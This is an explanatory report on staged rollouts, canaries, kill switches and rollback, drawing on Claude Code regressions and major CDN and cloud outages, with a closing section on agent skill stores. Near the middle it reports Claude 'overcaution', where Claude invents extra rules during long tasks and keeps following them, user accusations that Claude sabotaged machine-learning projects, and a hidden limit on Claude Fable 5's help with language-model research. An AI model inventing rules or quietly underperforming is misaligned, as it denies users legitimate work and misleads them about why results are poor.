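During a task, the harness normally sends Claude's earlier reasoning along with each new request, so that the model has the reasons for its previous decisions. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of this text in a *cache*, so the next request needs less processing. After an hour without activity the copy is gone, and the servers must process everything again. On 26 March Anthropic released a change to reduce this reprocessing. When a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code would remove the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history.

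Because of a bug, it also removed the old reasoning at every later step. If a developer returned from lunch and asked Claude to continue reorganising a program, by the third step Claude could no longer see why it had chosen its approach in the first. It therefore repeated itself and made odd choices. The removals also kept the servers from reusing the cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

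The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated internal experiment made it harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. It took them more than a week to find the cause.

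Anthropic described sessions left idle for an hour as a corner case. Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, that he had 11 of them open and probably spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. One person's habits can't show how common such use is, and Anthropic has not published the share of sessions that the bug affected.

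### Twenty-two words in a system prompt

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to write at length. That day, Anthropic added two sentences, 22 words in all, to Claude Code's system prompt, instructing the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. A tool call is an action such as editing a file. The text between actions can help the model work out what to do next, and Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems.

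Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. It had prepared the line for the new model, but Claude Code also sent it to the older ones.

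A 3% drop is easy to miss in a small test. One outside project tested Claude Code every day on 50 programming tasks, where a drop of three percentage points means one or two more failures. On Hacker News, a co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark that supplied the tasks, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Quality faults don't always last for weeks. In the same discussion, Thariq, of the Claude Code team, said that Anthropic had rolled back an earlier harness fault on 28 January 2026, two days after introducing it.

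### Does the postmortem explain all the complaints?

The length limit was in place for only four days, and it began long after most of the complaints did. The other two changes explain more of the complaints, but perhaps not all of them.

The most detailed complaint was an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes to Stella Laurenzo. The analysis found that Claude had begun doing less research before editing code. According to a note in the version benvanik (2026) posted in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, Claude produced the analysis, and only a summary survived for January, the month of normal performance. Another problem, raised by Cherny, was that Claude Code had been hiding the model's reasoning from users since February, so their stored logs could show less reasoning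 even if the model was doing as much as before.

But according to the complaint, reasoning dropped by about 67% in late February, before the first change in Anthropic's postmortem. Cherny's answer mentioned a switch on 9 February to *adaptive thinking*, in which the model sets how long it reasons. In a later post as bcherny, he wrote that he had examined one user's sessions, all at high effort, and found that Claude had invented facts on the turns where it had not reasoned at all. Anthropic does not list adaptive thinking among its three causes.

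Outside measurements of Claude's coding are inconclusive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. She also cites Veracode tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Those tests show almost no decline.

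Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. All three changes would have made Claude do less work, and Anthropic acknowledged to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. It denies ever intentionally degrading its models. Anthropic said it made the changes to shorten waits, which is also a real benefit, so it's impossible to tell from the changes alone which motive mattered more.

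Kennedy welcomed the postmortem but called the month's wait for it "crummy". LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal while a problem is happening. Anthropic could have listed its recent changes to prompts and defaults before it knew which one was at fault.

### Prompts and defaults as fleet-wide updates

Anthropic changed how Claude behaved for most Claude Code users at once by editing a default setting and the text of a system prompt, as CrowdStrike changed how its sensors behaved with a rule file. A prompt is harder to check than a rule file because a validator can count the fields in a rule, but the effect of a sentence depends on the model and the rest of the prompt. Anthropic says the length limit made Claude worse in combination with other prompt changes.

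A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that someone working with Claude directly notices worse answers and adjusts, but an automated process may pass them on through several more tasks.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they are meant for. More of its staff will use the exact public build. For any change that might make Claude less capable, it will add soak periods and a gradual rollout.

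The prompt evaluations would probably have caught the length limit, since one of them eventually did. Wider use of the public build is less certain to have caught the caching bug, because engineers missed it on that build. The soak periods only help if somebody recognises beforehand that a change could make Claude less capable. That risk was clear for the effort setting, but the caching change looked like a simple saving, and the traffic change of August 2025 looked routine.

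Suppliers can also lower quality on purpose through the same channels. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly limited the model's help with some research on language models. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which stated that the limits "will not be visible to the user" and listed prompt modification as one method. Anthropic withdrew the limits on 10 June, after two days, and said it would tell users when it blocked or redirected a request (Infobae, *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic*, 2026).

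In November users again accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Anthropic denied it and blamed part of the trouble on "overcaution", in which Claude invents extra rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. A user who gets a poor answer can't easily tell this flaw from a faulty update or a deliberate limit. Breunig notes that a model's apology is not evidence of anything, so asking Claude doesn't help.

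Frequent releases make the cause of a decline harder to find, even for Anthropic. The *Claude Code changelog* lists about 130 versions in the 151 days after the 20 April fix. If each version had a week-long soak period, about six would be soaking at any time, and engineers who noticed a decline would have to work out which one had caused it.

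## What a staged rollout would have caught

Most of the suppliers in these cases promised more gradual releases afterwards. Staged rollouts would have confined several of the failures to a small part of the fleet, but other faulty changes had been rolled out in stages and no one stopped them.

| Case | What the supplier pushed | Staged? | When harm appeared | Would a canary have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
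| Symantec, May 2007 | Signature file | Apparently not | At the next restart | Only on a restarted PC with the affected Chinese edition of Windows |
| McAfee, April 2010 | Signature file | No | When the scanner checked running programs | Yes, with Windows XP Service Pack 3 and the right scanner setting |
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | Firewall rule | No | Within three minutes | Yes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Detection rules | No | Probably within minutes | Yes |
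| OpenAI, April 2025 | New version of GPT-4o | A/B test, then everyone within two days | In the first conversations | Not with the metrics OpenAI relied on |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Policy record that activated faulty code | Code yes, record no | Within minutes of the record | Yes, if one region had received the record first |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Server and compiler changes | Yes | At once, but only in some answers | Not with the tests Anthropic ran |
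| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Customers' settings | Yes | About five minutes after the change | Yes, with a slightly longer wait |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Feature file for bot detection | No | Within minutes | The crashes yes, the false scores only with a check on scores |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Setting that turned off a firewall rule | No | Almost at once | Yes, on the old proxy |
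| Anthropic, April 2026 | 22 words in Claude Code's system prompt | Apparently not | At once, as a small drop in quality | Only with a large and varied test |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Code fix from July | Yes | More than three months later | No |

CrowdStrike's rules, Google's policy record and Cloudflare's three changes each went to the whole fleet at once and caused obvious failures within minutes. A canary would very probably have limited the damage from all five. The changes that went out in stages caused harm that came later or was harder to notice.

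This contrast makes canaries look less useful than they are. When a canary stops a bad update, it prevents an outage and usually nobody reports it publicly, so a list of well-known failures leaves out the successes. Waze, the navigation app company, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. That article promotes a canary tool Google helped to build, so the estimate may be generous. Even if it is accurate, other safeguards are needed for the remaining three-quarters of incidents.

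### How many machines reveal a crash

Suppose an update breaks a share *p* of the machines that receive it. A randomly chosen machine survives with probability 1 − p, and all *n* machines in a canary survive with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If an update breaks a fraction p of machines, a canary group needs about 3/p machines to have a 95% chance of including at least one that breaks. (The chance that none of n machines breaks is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 5%.) If the update breaks one machine in 1,000, the canary group needs about 3,000 machines.

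If the 8.5 million computers that crashed in July 2024 had been CrowdStrike's whole fleet, a canary group of 0.1% would have contained 8,500 machines. A file that crashed machines immediately would have taken most of the group offline within minutes, and CrowdStrike could have stopped the rollout before the other 8,491,500 machines received it. At half an hour per repair, the repair work would have fallen from 4.25 million hours to 4,250. Even if the file crashed only one machine in 1,000, there would have been a 99.98% chance of at least one crash in the canary group.

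One crash is a useful warning only if crashes are otherwise very rare. If 1% of computers normally go offline in any hour, about 85 of the 8,500 would do so even without a faulty update. That number would often vary by nine in either direction by chance, so eight or nine extra crashes could easily go unnoticed.

For this reason, Google's automatic canary service tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than a control group, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms (*canary analysis*, 2018). *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to the widely used release tool Spinnaker, recommends a control group that runs the old version, has the same size and traffic as the canary, and starts at the same time. Otherwise a difference might come from the restart rather than the update, since a newly started server is often slow until its cache fills.

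### How many tasks reveal worse answers

Language models fail some tasks even when nothing is wrong, so one failure reveals nothing. A tester has to compare success rates, and a rough formula for the number of tasks in each of two equal groups is:

```
16 × p × (1 − p) / d²
```

Here *p* is the normal success rate and *d* is the drop to detect. With this many tasks, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. To detect an update that lowers a model's success rate from 70% to 67%, each group needs 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.03², or about 3,700 tasks. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many tasks, because the formula divides by *d* squared.

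The outside project that tested Claude Code on 50 tasks a day would need about 75 days to run 3,700 tasks, but Anthropic's length limit was in place for only four days. Running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, as the SWE-bench co-author recommended, would reach that number in two or three days at most. The formula assumes the two groups get different tasks. Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number needed, because differences in difficulty then cancel out.

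A fault that affects only a few requests is far harder to find this way. Anthropic's routing error initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. If it had cut the success rate on those requests from 70% to 35%, the overall rate would have dropped by only 0.28 percentage points, and detecting that drop would have taken about 430,000 tasks in each group.

By the same formula, detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% in the share of computers that go offline takes about 158,000 machines in each group, while detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes only a few hundred. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* similarly describes a canary as too small for subtle measurements but large enough to detect a fivefold increase in crashes.

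A larger canary produces better evidence but exposes more users to a bad update, and a longer one delays the update for everyone else. Davidovič's talk on Google's methods, *Canarying Well* (2018), covered how to run canaries on large populations. According to New Relic's *canary deploys best practices*, he called the balance between time, size and choice of metrics "the triangle of canarying".

### When the vulnerable machines are elsewhere

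If a fault affects a configuration found on one machine in 10,000, a canary group of 8,500 randomly chosen machines has only a 57% chance of including an affected one. A 95% chance requires 30,000 machines, but a single machine is enough if the supplier knows which configuration to test.

Many canary groups are not random samples, because suppliers often start with their own staff. If every computer in Symantec's first ring had used English-language Windows, the ring would not have revealed the fault that affected the Chinese edition, however many computers it included.

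David Weston, who runs operating system security at Microsoft, told CRN in *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices* that rings need the right mix of machines to avoid "false assumptions" about location and hardware. He also said that safe deployment limits any fault to a small part of the population, "regardless of what the issue is". The Microsoft 365 outage later showed that this second claim was too strong.

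Microsoft suggests that Defender customers put less valuable machines in the early rings and more valuable ones in later rings. This limits the damage from a bad update, but a hospital's office PCs may not have the software or drivers that its operating theatres use. Adding a spare theatre computer to the first ring would test an update better than adding another hundred office PCs.

### When the trigger comes too late

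A slightly longer soak time would have caught the Azure Front Door crash. Waiting longer could not realistically have revealed the Microsoft 365 defect, which appeared only under an unusual combination of traffic and missing servers.

Suppose such a combination occurs at random about once every 100 days. A week-long soak has a 7% chance of including it, and the soak would have to last 300 days to have a 95% chance. Using more canary machines may not help, because the traffic peak reaches them all at the same time.

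A load test can create the condition instead, but only if engineers reproduce the right kind of traffic as well as the right amount.

### When the metric is wrong

A larger canary group would not have caught OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o or the false bot scores from Cloudflare's old proxy, because neither company was measuring the harm.

If a supplier measures the harm, its engineers can mark that metric as critical in Spinnaker, so that the canary fails whenever that metric does, even if the others are good. OpenAI could have treated a sycophancy test the same way.

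But each added metric raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team checks 20 independent metrics, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless update will trigger at least one alarm 64% of the time. Google considers a canary useful only if it identifies good releases as reliably as bad ones. The team could bring the overall false-alarm rate back to about 5% by reducing the rate for each metric to 0.25%, but detecting the drop from 70% to 67% would then take about 7,000 tasks per group, nearly twice as many as before.

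### When the data takes another route

No region received a policy with blank fields while Google was releasing its new Service Control code. No machines failed as a result, so the release could not have revealed the fault, however many servers ran the new code. The missing input in CrowdStrike's sensor went undetected for the same reason.

Suppliers have to stage data as well as code, because either can complete the combination that causes a crash.

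### When waiting does more harm

Delaying a security update leaves machines exposed. A simple comparison of this risk with the risk of a crash uses four quantities: the chance per hour that an attacker breaks into an unprotected machine, the damage from a break-in, the chance that an update crashes the fleet, and the damage from a crash.

```
Harm from waiting, per machine:
  hours of delay × chance of a break-in per hour × cost of a break-in

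Harm from immediate release, per machine:
  chance of a bad update × cost of a crash
```

Suppose one update in 10,000 would crash every machine. At CrowdStrike's 2024 rate of 10 to 12 updates a day, that would be about one crash every two and a half years. Suppose also that a break-in does 100 times as much harm as a crash on one machine. Delaying each update by an hour would then do as much harm as it prevents if attackers broke into one in a million unprotected machines during that hour, or eight or nine in a fleet of 8.5 million.

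A fast-spreading worm could easily exceed that rate, and the supplier should then release the protection quickly. A rule meant to gather data on possible techniques, like CrowdStrike's, probably prevents almost no break-ins in an hour.

The delay can usually be shorter than an hour. An immediate crash shows up within minutes, so even an urgent update can go through a ten-minute canary. In this example, a ten-minute delay would still be worthwhile unless attackers broke into more than six machines in a million per hour.

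The comparison exaggerates the benefit of waiting by assuming that the canary detects every bad update. It also treats each machine separately, but attackers may use one computer to reach a whole company, and a simultaneous crash can leave every hospital in a city short of technicians. The break-in rate is the hardest number to find.

A service with a 99.99% availability target can be unavailable for about four minutes a month. Once it has used up this allowance, the team stops releasing changes, except for urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the errors, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*.

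### Many more security fixes

Microsoft has been fixing many times more vulnerabilities since it began using AI to look for them. In October 2026 it fixed 1,413, compared with 180 a year earlier and 1,273 in all of 2025 (Cybernews, *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total*, 2026). The official count for November was 1,094 (Otto, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, 2026), up from just over 60 in November 2025 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, November 2025 Edition*, 2025).

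Totals vary between sources, partly because some lists include flaws in Chromium, the browser engine that Microsoft's Edge shares with Google's Chrome. The Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research group, counted 1,415 flaws for October, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026) counted 1,235 for November. In July, Chromium flaws would have added 480 to the Zero Day Initiative's count of 621, which its own researcher Dustin Childs called "anyone's guess", according to iTnews' *Microsoft's July security patch fest brings on the 'bug apocalypse'* (2026). These differences don't change the trend. ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026) gives the Zero Day Initiative's earlier counts as 163 in April, 138 in May and 208 in June.

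Microsoft combines fixes into monthly packages, so the number of updates does not rise in proportion to the number of fixes, but each package now contains more changes that could go wrong. If every fix independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious fault, the chance of a package causing one would rise from about 0.2% with 180 fixes to 1.4% with 1,413. Engineers would also have more changes to examine when something broke. In May, Microsoft (2026) told customers to expect urgent updates outside the monthly schedule more often.

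Attackers appear to use few of these vulnerabilities. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a comparison by Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti. About 95,000 vulnerabilities were catalogued across all suppliers in 2026, and the American government added 217 to its list of those known to be exploited. The ratio of about one in 440 is rough, because some additions may be older flaws and attackers may be using others that nobody has noticed. Goettl recommends acting quickly on the exploited ones and leaving the rest on the normal schedule.

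The best argument against slow staging is that attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the old and new code. They can do this as soon as the first ring receives the patch, then attack machines in the later rings. Childs, quoted by Otto, thinks AI is better at finding flaws this way than at finding new ones in software whose source code is secret. In September he had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, according to CyberScoop (2026). In October the American cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with one flaw that attackers were already using. That deadline still leaves time for a canary lasting several hours.

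### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft 365, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several others had outages. According to WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), Senator Mark Warner saw "good reason to believe" that they were unintended effects of making systems safer. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributes most of the outages to upgrades that went wrong and links the problem to the large number of bugs that AI has discovered.

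The published causes support only part of this. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) collected reports on nine outages, only one of which, at the National Security Agency, explicitly involved patching vulnerabilities. The agency was fixing flaws in the programming language PHP, and some systems did not restart as expected. A canary that included a restart might have revealed the problem. At Workday, which runs payroll and personnel systems, a backup site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases. Microsoft has not specified the purpose of its July fix.

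The FAA grounded flights across the country for more than four hours because its network became saturated. It suspects that a new router at one site in Arkansas triggered the outage. A small first stage limits the damage only if a failure there can't spread to everyone else.

Downdetector received 6.4 million American outage reports in the week to 17 November, four times the usual number, but Mark Giles, research director at its parent company, called the timing "a bit of a coincidence" (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). The site records slightly more than one large outage a week on average, and that week had four. If large outages occurred independently at a rate of 1.1 a week, four or more would fall in the same week once or twice a year, so coincidence is plausible.

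Giles also said outages had become less common since about 2022. That trend is weak evidence about the effect of the new patches, because Microsoft's monthly totals jumped only in July 2026 and Downdetector data can't show what caused an outage.

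## Stopping a bad update and undoing it

A supplier that has sent out a bad update has to stop sending it, disable the function that is doing harm, restore a good version on the machines that have the bad one, and repair any damage. People often call all of this "rolling back", but the steps can take very different amounts of time. CrowdStrike stopped sending its faulty file after 78 minutes, while its customers spent days restoring the computers that already had it.

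Engineers usually have to find the cause as well, and in several cases that took longer than anything else.

| Case | Slowest part | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2010 | Repair | Technicians had to put svchost.exe back on each PC |
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | Finding the cause, then disabling the rule | Engineers could not log in to use the kill switch |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Restoring | Crashed computers could not download the corrected file |
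| OpenAI, April 2025 | Restoring | OpenAI took about a day over the rollback to keep ChatGPT stable |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Restoring, in the largest region | Restarting servers overloaded their database |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Restoring | Each server had to rebuild its configuration |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Finding the cause | The fault came and went, like an attack |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Starting the reversal | Security controls kept staff from their tools |
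| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Repair | The faulty program had deleted customers' settings |
| Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | Finding the cause | Claude gave worse answers but no errors that engineers could count |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Restoring | The usual tools could not quickly reverse a change from July |

In the February outage, an engineer stopped the faulty program after 50 minutes, but repairing the damage took more than four hours after that. About 800 of the 1,100 missing address blocks only needed to be announced again, which some customers did themselves from the dashboard. For the other 300, according to Tuber and Trumic, the program had also removed the settings that connected the addresses to Cloudflare's products, so engineers had to send those settings to every machine again.

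Suppliers can sometimes keep damage from growing while they work on the fault. During the Microsoft 365 outage, Exchange Online extended its time limit for retrying message delivery from 24 to 48 hours, El Cronista reported.

Stopping delivery is the only step that doesn't require a diagnosis. At Azure Front Door, ConfigShield blocked all further changes before any engineer began investigating. Cloudflare, by contrast, kept distributing new feature files for almost three hours in November 2025. If it had frozen all automatic updates at the first errors, its servers would have kept whichever file they had. A good file would have ended the outage, and a bad one would at least have caused a constant failure, which would have looked less like an attack.

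### A kill switch that works during an outage

A kill switch is a setting that a program checks each time before it runs a risky function. If the setting is off, the program skips the function and does something simpler. In an emergency, an engineer turns the setting off, and a distribution system copies the change to every machine.

Any of these steps can fail. Cloudflare's engineers could not reach their switch in 2019, and Google's switch took 40 minutes to reach every region in 2025. If a program crashes at startup before it reads the setting, changing the setting has no effect, so the program should read it first. Engineers also need a way to change the setting that doesn't pass through the broken service, and permission to use it. Until its recent repairs, Cloudflare gave emergency access to only a handful of people, and they had few tools.

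Congdon suspects that Google relied on its red button instead of a feature flag, perhaps expecting the button to work faster than it did. With only a kill switch, a new feature can do harm until somebody turns it off, while a flag keeps the feature off by default.

A central kill switch changes the whole fleet at once, so it can cause the kind of outage it is meant to end. After its November outage, Cloudflare planned to add more global kill switches, but using an existing one caused its next outage 17 days later.

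Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches, because systems will always behave unexpectedly and engineers benefit from having more ways to adjust them while they run. That is a good reason to have the switches, but each one also adds code that rarely runs. Cloudflare's rules have only a few kinds of action, so a short test could have switched off one rule of each kind, including "execute", and then sent some requests.

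Such a test is more useful when the switch can do less. If a switch can only turn off one named function, engineers can try every possible result, but if it can also deliver new rules or values, there are far too many to try.

How quickly to use a switch depends on the state of the fleet. If the service is already down everywhere, an immediate global change usually can't do much more harm. If the service is healthy, turning something off is an ordinary change and can go to a canary first, as Cloudflare could have done on 5 December. If only some regions are failing, engineers can first try the switch in one of them for a minute or two.

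Switches that turn off security checks need more care even in a total outage, because they can let in people the outage was keeping out.

### Failing open and failing closed

A program whose check has stopped working can fail open and continue without the check, or fail closed and refuse to continue.

Cloudflare's login service, Access, failed closed in November 2025, as it had in June: people who could not log in saw an error page, and none reached the application behind it. This is probably the right choice for a company's payroll system, since a few hours without payroll do less harm than a few hours in which anyone can read it. An attacker may also be able to make a check fail on purpose, and if the check fails open, the attacker can get in without a password.

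If a website's bot detection stops working, failing open lets in some unwanted automated traffic but avoids blocking every visitor. Cloudflare concluded that its proxy should have let traffic through with a "passable classification" when the bot module failed.

The substitute value matters, though. If Cloudflare's old proxy had given requests a score meaning "unknown" in November instead of zero, each customer could have decided how to handle them. Cloudflare later said some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. A ticket seller targeted by bots might well choose differently from a newspaper.

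Failing open can also become unsafe over time. On 18 July 2025, a device that controlled part of Google's network became disconnected. The network failed open and customers noticed nothing at first, according to a copy of Google's report posted on Pingoru. Eleven minutes after engineers had identified the cause, the network's layout changed and it began sending traffic along poor routes. Some links became congested and lost data. A system that has failed open therefore needs an alarm, even if everything still seems to work.

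There is often a third option, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale" and now tries first: the program keeps using the last data that worked.

### Keeping a copy that works

To fail stale, a machine has to keep the old file until the new one has passed its checks. It saves the new file beside the old one, checks its size and format, and loads it in a separate process. It switches to the new file only if that process doesn't crash. If any step fails, the machine keeps the old file and reports the problem.

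Azure Front Door uses Microsoft's Food Taster for the separate loading. In a January 2026 drill, engineers gave it a deliberately faulty configuration. Tiwari and colleagues reported in March that Food Taster crashed, the system halted the update within about five seconds, and customer traffic was not affected. The drill is only modest evidence that the safeguard works, because the engineers chose the fault.

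The checks can miss a fault, as Front Door's did in October 2025, and the supplier may then label a bad copy as the last known good. It is safer to keep several old copies and give a new one that label only after it has survived a full soak time and a restart.

A machine can also lose its saved copy of a good configuration. Each Front Door server kept a local cache of customers' configurations, already translated into the form its programs use. With the cache, a server could recover from a crash of its master process in about an hour. On 29 October a defect in the recovery process invalidated the cache, so reloading took about four and a half hours instead. Microsoft has since changed the servers to discard only the faulty customer's configuration.

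Even an hour is a long time for a service like this. Tiwari and colleagues traced the delay to loading almost every customer's configuration before serving anyone. Under a design that Microsoft planned to finish in April 2026, each site first loads the configurations of customers who are usually active there, and loads the others when a request for them arrives. Microsoft aims to recover any site, or all of them, in about ten minutes. Recovery time should then depend on how many customers are active rather than how many have signed up.

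Engineers call a system *statically stable* if it can keep doing its current work when the system that sends it changes has failed. Front Door's worker processes now do this. If the master process crashes, they keep running with their existing configuration, though they cannot accept a new one. Cloudflare plans something similar for customers' addresses. Its servers would receive tested snapshots of the address database, so engineers could return to an earlier snapshot if the database went wrong. Customers could not change their settings in the meantime, which would be a problem for any who needed to redirect traffic during an attack.

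None of the suppliers in these cases appears to have published how often its rollbacks fail. Rollback worked quickly for Cloudflare in December 2025, but the usual tools were little help at Front Door or Microsoft 365. These cases probably make rollback look less reliable than it is because, as with canaries, successes rarely lead to a published report.

### Escaping a crash loop

A good copy on the disk is of no use to a computer that loads the bad one every time it starts. A *boot counter* can break the loop:

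```
At each start, before loading any content:
    add 1 to the counter and save it to disk
    if the counter has reached 3:
        reject the newest content and load the last known good
    otherwise:
        load the newest content
After 10 minutes of normal running:
    set the counter back to 0
```

With such a counter, a computer hit by CrowdStrike's July 2024 file would have crashed again after its first two restarts. On the third restart, the sensor would have loaded the previous version of Channel File 291, and the computer could have stayed on long enough to download the correction. Most customers' outages would have lasted minutes, and few customers would have needed a technician.

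The ten-minute reset time matters because Front Door's servers crashed about five minutes after receiving the bad data, and a counter that reset after two minutes would never have reached three. A counter helps only if there is a good copy to fall back on. Google's Service Control read the bad policy from a shared database at every start, so it would have had to keep its own earlier copy. A counter also could not have replaced the Windows file that McAfee's scanner removed.

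If a crash counter makes security software drop its latest rules after three crashes, an attacker who can cause those crashes could remove the rules. This risk is a reason to drop only recent content and leave the rest of the protection running.

If no version will start, the computer needs a separate recovery channel, such as Microsoft's Quick Machine Recovery. The channel must not depend on anything the same fault can disable. In 2024, for example, some organisations' BitLocker keys were held on servers that had also crashed.

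### Restarting without overloading the database

Machines that recover together can overload a system they all need, as copies of Google's Service Control did in us-central1.

Suppose 1,000 servers restart at the same moment and all query a database that can answer 100 of them a second. If every server retries each second, the database keeps receiving up to ten times the load it can handle, and it may answer almost none of them because it spends its time on requests that have already expired. Longer waits alone do not help much, because if every server waits two seconds, then four, then eight, all 1,000 still retry at the same time.

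With randomised exponential backoff, each server picks a random wait within a limit that doubles after every failure:

| Retry | Random wait | Average requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 2 seconds | 500 |
| Second | 0 to 4 seconds | 250 |
| Third | 0 to 8 seconds | 125 |
| Fourth | 0 to 16 seconds | 63 |

Even if every earlier attempt had failed, the database could keep up by about the fourth retry, although the table leaves out some overlap between retries. However, some servers may sit idle for several seconds after the database has recovered, so the wait needs an upper limit.

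Hochstein guesses that backoff is hard to test because a system is rarely in a state where it needs backoff. Engineers can create that state by restarting a whole test region at once.

Backoff slows retries only from programs that use it. After Cloudflare restored its feature file in November 2025, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard. Diagnostic tools can also add to the load. Earlier that day, Cloudflare's systems had used so much processing power attaching extra debugging information to every unexpected error that the network slowed down.

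### Partitions that don't pass on every failure

A supplier can divide its service into partitions, also called cells, to limit how far a bad update and the overload that follows can spread. Each partition has its own servers and handles only some of the customers. The supplier updates one partition and checks it before updating the next.

Releases can still be frequent. Cloudflare started more than 50 in one week in 2026 on Workers, a partitioned service that runs customers' programs, often with several in progress at once. Non-paying customers take more of the risk because they get each change first, but a fault should reach only a small percentage of them before the system reverses the change.

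Partitions fail if they can overload one another. According to a Microsoft notice quoted by The Stack, as broken Front Door servers dropped out in October 2025, traffic spread unevenly over the healthy ones and caused problems even in regions that were partly working. Microsoft 365's partitions failed on a larger scale a year later.

If ten partitions each carry 70 units of traffic and can handle 100, three can fail and the other seven can take over their traffic, but those seven are then exactly full. If a fourth fails, each of the remaining six would have to carry about 117 units, and all of them may collapse. If every partition instead rejects traffic above 90 units, those six still serve 540 of the original 700 units, or 77%. However, after only three failures, this cap turns away a tenth of the traffic even though the remaining seven partitions could have handled all of it.

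Dividing customers into groups doesn't stop a fault from spreading between products that depend on each other. In November 2025, a fault spread from Cloudflare's bot detection to its dashboard. Cloudflare therefore began reviewing the connections between its critical products, assuming that each one will fail at some point.

Every Front Door server handles thousands of customers, and Tiwari and colleagues consider it impractical to give each customer separate hardware or virtual machines. Microsoft planned to divide the service into much smaller cells by June 2026. Loading a customer's configuration only when a request arrives should also help, because most sites would have no traffic for that customer and would never load a faulty configuration. At sites that did receive a request, the fault should affect only one worker process.

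## How shared skill stores send changes to AI agents

An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task, such as reviewing code or filling in a PDF form. People who built neither the model nor the program that runs the agent can write skills for it. Many agents may get their skills from one store, which makes them a fleet. A revised skill is a content update, since the model and the program around it stay the same.

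Evidence about revised skills comes from experiments and surveys of repositories, not from outage reports. Applying lessons from the CrowdStrike or Cloudflare outages to a skill store is therefore partly an argument by analogy.

### What is in the folder

A skill is a folder with one compulsory file, SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a short description and continues with instructions in ordinary text. *Skilldex* (2026), which proposes a program for installing skills, lists three optional subfolders, for scripts, reference documents and other files such as images. An invented example:

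```
release-notes/
    SKILL.md
        name: release-notes
        description: Use when the user is about to publish a new version
        1. Run scripts/list_changes.py
        2. Group the changes as described in references/style.md
        3. Show the draft to the user before publishing it
    scripts/list_changes.py
    references/style.md
```

Agents load skills in stages to save space in the context window. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system prompt contains only each skill's name and description. The agent reads a skill's instructions once it decides the task calls for that skill, and opens the skill's other files when it needs them.

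An edit to the instructions therefore affects only sessions that use the skill. An edit to the description can affect any session, because it influences when the agent chooses the skill. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skills on GitHub, describes a design skill whose developer added keywords about visualisation so that agents would use it for those requests too. If such keywords are too broad, agents can start using a skill for tasks nobody has tested it on.

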